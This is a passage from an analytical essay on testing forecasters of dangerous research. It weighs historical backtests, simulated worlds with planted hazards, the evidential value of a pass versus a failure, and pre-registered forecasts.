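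Ćirković anticipates the objection that if nobody predicted a technology, its links to existing knowledge were probably weak. This is similar to Zahavy's claim that models can't leap to new premises. Backtests could help settle this disagreement. A tester could build such a map from the literature of each of three years, 1930, 1950 and 1970, and count how many of the hazards that followed were on it. The 1970 map would probably have included CFCs, but the 1930 map could hardly have included a fission weapon, except as a blank region labelled "atomic energy".

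### Knowledge that isn't in the literature

A tester can only use cases that historians have explained, so the documents needed for the explanation tend to exist. There may be no such documents for a new hazard. Evans points out that engineers in 1800 knew a great deal that they never put in manuals, and suggests recovering some of it from pictures of their machines and tools. Today's researchers also have skills they haven't written down, and companies keep much of their research secret.

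A forecaster also needs some facts from outside the research. Nielsen notes that whether something can cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems already make antibodies against it. Someone who had read every paper on a virus might still need a recent survey of blood samples.

A model consulted about current research could have an advantage over one tested on past discoveries, because it can ask the researchers questions, request a measurement, or read a company's files if the company allows it. A vintage model asked about CFCs as of 1970 can't request measurements like those Lovelock made at sea in 1971. A test that limits a model to old publications may therefore underestimate what the same method could do now.

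### Invented worlds

If history contains no unprecedented hazards, testers can invent some. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) puts AI agents in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as hidden kinds of particle, extra dimensions, or forces that change over time. An agent proposes experiments, receives the results from the simulator, and tries to work out the laws. It can't rely on memorized answers because nobody has written about these worlds.

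Someone could build a hazard test in the same way by planting a danger in some of the worlds, giving the forecaster the experiments done so far, and asking which of the planned ones would be harmful. Nielsen's planet would make a good case. The tester could generate thousands of worlds and run each one with and without precautions, which would settle the kind of dispute that still surrounds recombinant DNA. The results could also include disasters that left no survivors in the simulated world.

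Designers of these tests can plant only dangers they have thought of, and simulated worlds have no real customers, rivals or governments. A good result would show that a forecaster can reason from unfamiliar laws of nature to a physical danger, the skill that historical cases test worst. Testing forecasts of how people and institutions behave would still require historical cases.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

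Oreskes and colleagues point out that a model can match the data and still be wrong, whereas a mismatch shows that something in the model is wrong. This asymmetry also applies to forecasts, though less strictly, because they are only probabilities.

Suppose that, before testing, we think a method has a 30% chance of being sound, meaning that it would work on new hazards. The method passes the test if a model using it ranks most past hazards above their controls. An unsound method may also pass because of leaked text, errors that cancel out, or patterns that hold only for old hazards.

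| Model used in the test | Sound methods that pass | Unsound methods that pass | Probability of soundness after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and clean | 90% | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| Capable, with hindsight | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Clean but weak | 10% | 5% | 46% | 29% |

If the model is capable and its training data doesn't include the discoveries being tested, a pass triples the odds that the method is sound, and a failure divides them by seven. Even after a pass, the method is only slightly more likely than not to work on new hazards, and after a failure there is little reason to keep using it. A failure by a weak model is almost no evidence against the method. If the training data does include the discoveries, a pass is almost no evidence for the method, but a failure means the method is probably bad.

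The figures assume a fair test. A sound method would probably miss fission in 1935, so that case shouldn't count against it. A method that searches a database of chemical structures would fail in 1930 because the database didn't exist. Oreskes and colleagues point out that every prediction depends on extra assumptions, and that when a prediction fails, it is often hard to tell which assumption was wrong. In a backtest, a prediction could fail because the case was mislabeled, a journal was missing or the question was poorly worded.

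This gives developers an excuse for any bad result. Modellers in the earth sciences typically keep adjusting a model until it fits, according to Oreskes and colleagues, who call the result "forced empirical adequacy". By contrast, the philosopher Karl Popper admired Einstein's theory because it made predictions that could have proved it wrong. A developer could take that risk too by announcing, before the test, which results would make them abandon the method.

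### Registering forecasts now

Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by making dated predictions about research that is under way and waiting to see what happens. Hindsight can't influence the predictions because the outcomes aren't known yet. The forecasts also come from the system people are consulting at the time, and they concern the newest science.

The main drawback is how long this takes. Suppose a group registers forecasts for 1,000 lines of research every year, one line in 200 is dangerous, and the harms appear evenly over the following thirty years. The group will have seen two or three harms after five years, about nine after ten, and about 35 after twenty. The early ones will mostly be accidents and poisonings, because damage like that from CFCs takes decades to show. By then the forecasting model will be long out of date, so the results will again be evidence about a method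 rather than about current models.

People can still act on the warnings after forecasts are registered, and publishing a list of the most dangerous research could help someone who wanted to do harm. Nielsen describes how Ted Taylor, a nuclear weapons designer, said in a published interview that a crude bomb would be simple to make, and how a physicist who read it went on to work out a design. The group could keep its forecasts sealed and publish only a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would reveal any later editing. But hiding a serious warning for the sake of a clean experiment would be hard to justify. It would be better to tell the researchers and their funder about any warning above the threshold for action, and to score those cases on technical steps that precautions don't affect.

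Such steps also give faster results. Within a year or two, a forecaster could learn whether an engineered microbe survives in soil, or whether a second laboratory can repeat a surprising measurement. A few hundred questions like these would show whether the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated on ongoing research, but not whether it can tell which measurements matter.

Developers could also archive a complete copy of one of today's best forecasting systems, including its prompts and the documents it can search. Testers in 2036 could then question it about the research of 2026. The model would be highly capable and certain to contain no information about the outcomes, a combination nobody can build for 1938. Someone would need to draw a random sample of research projects now, before anyone knows which ones will become notorious.
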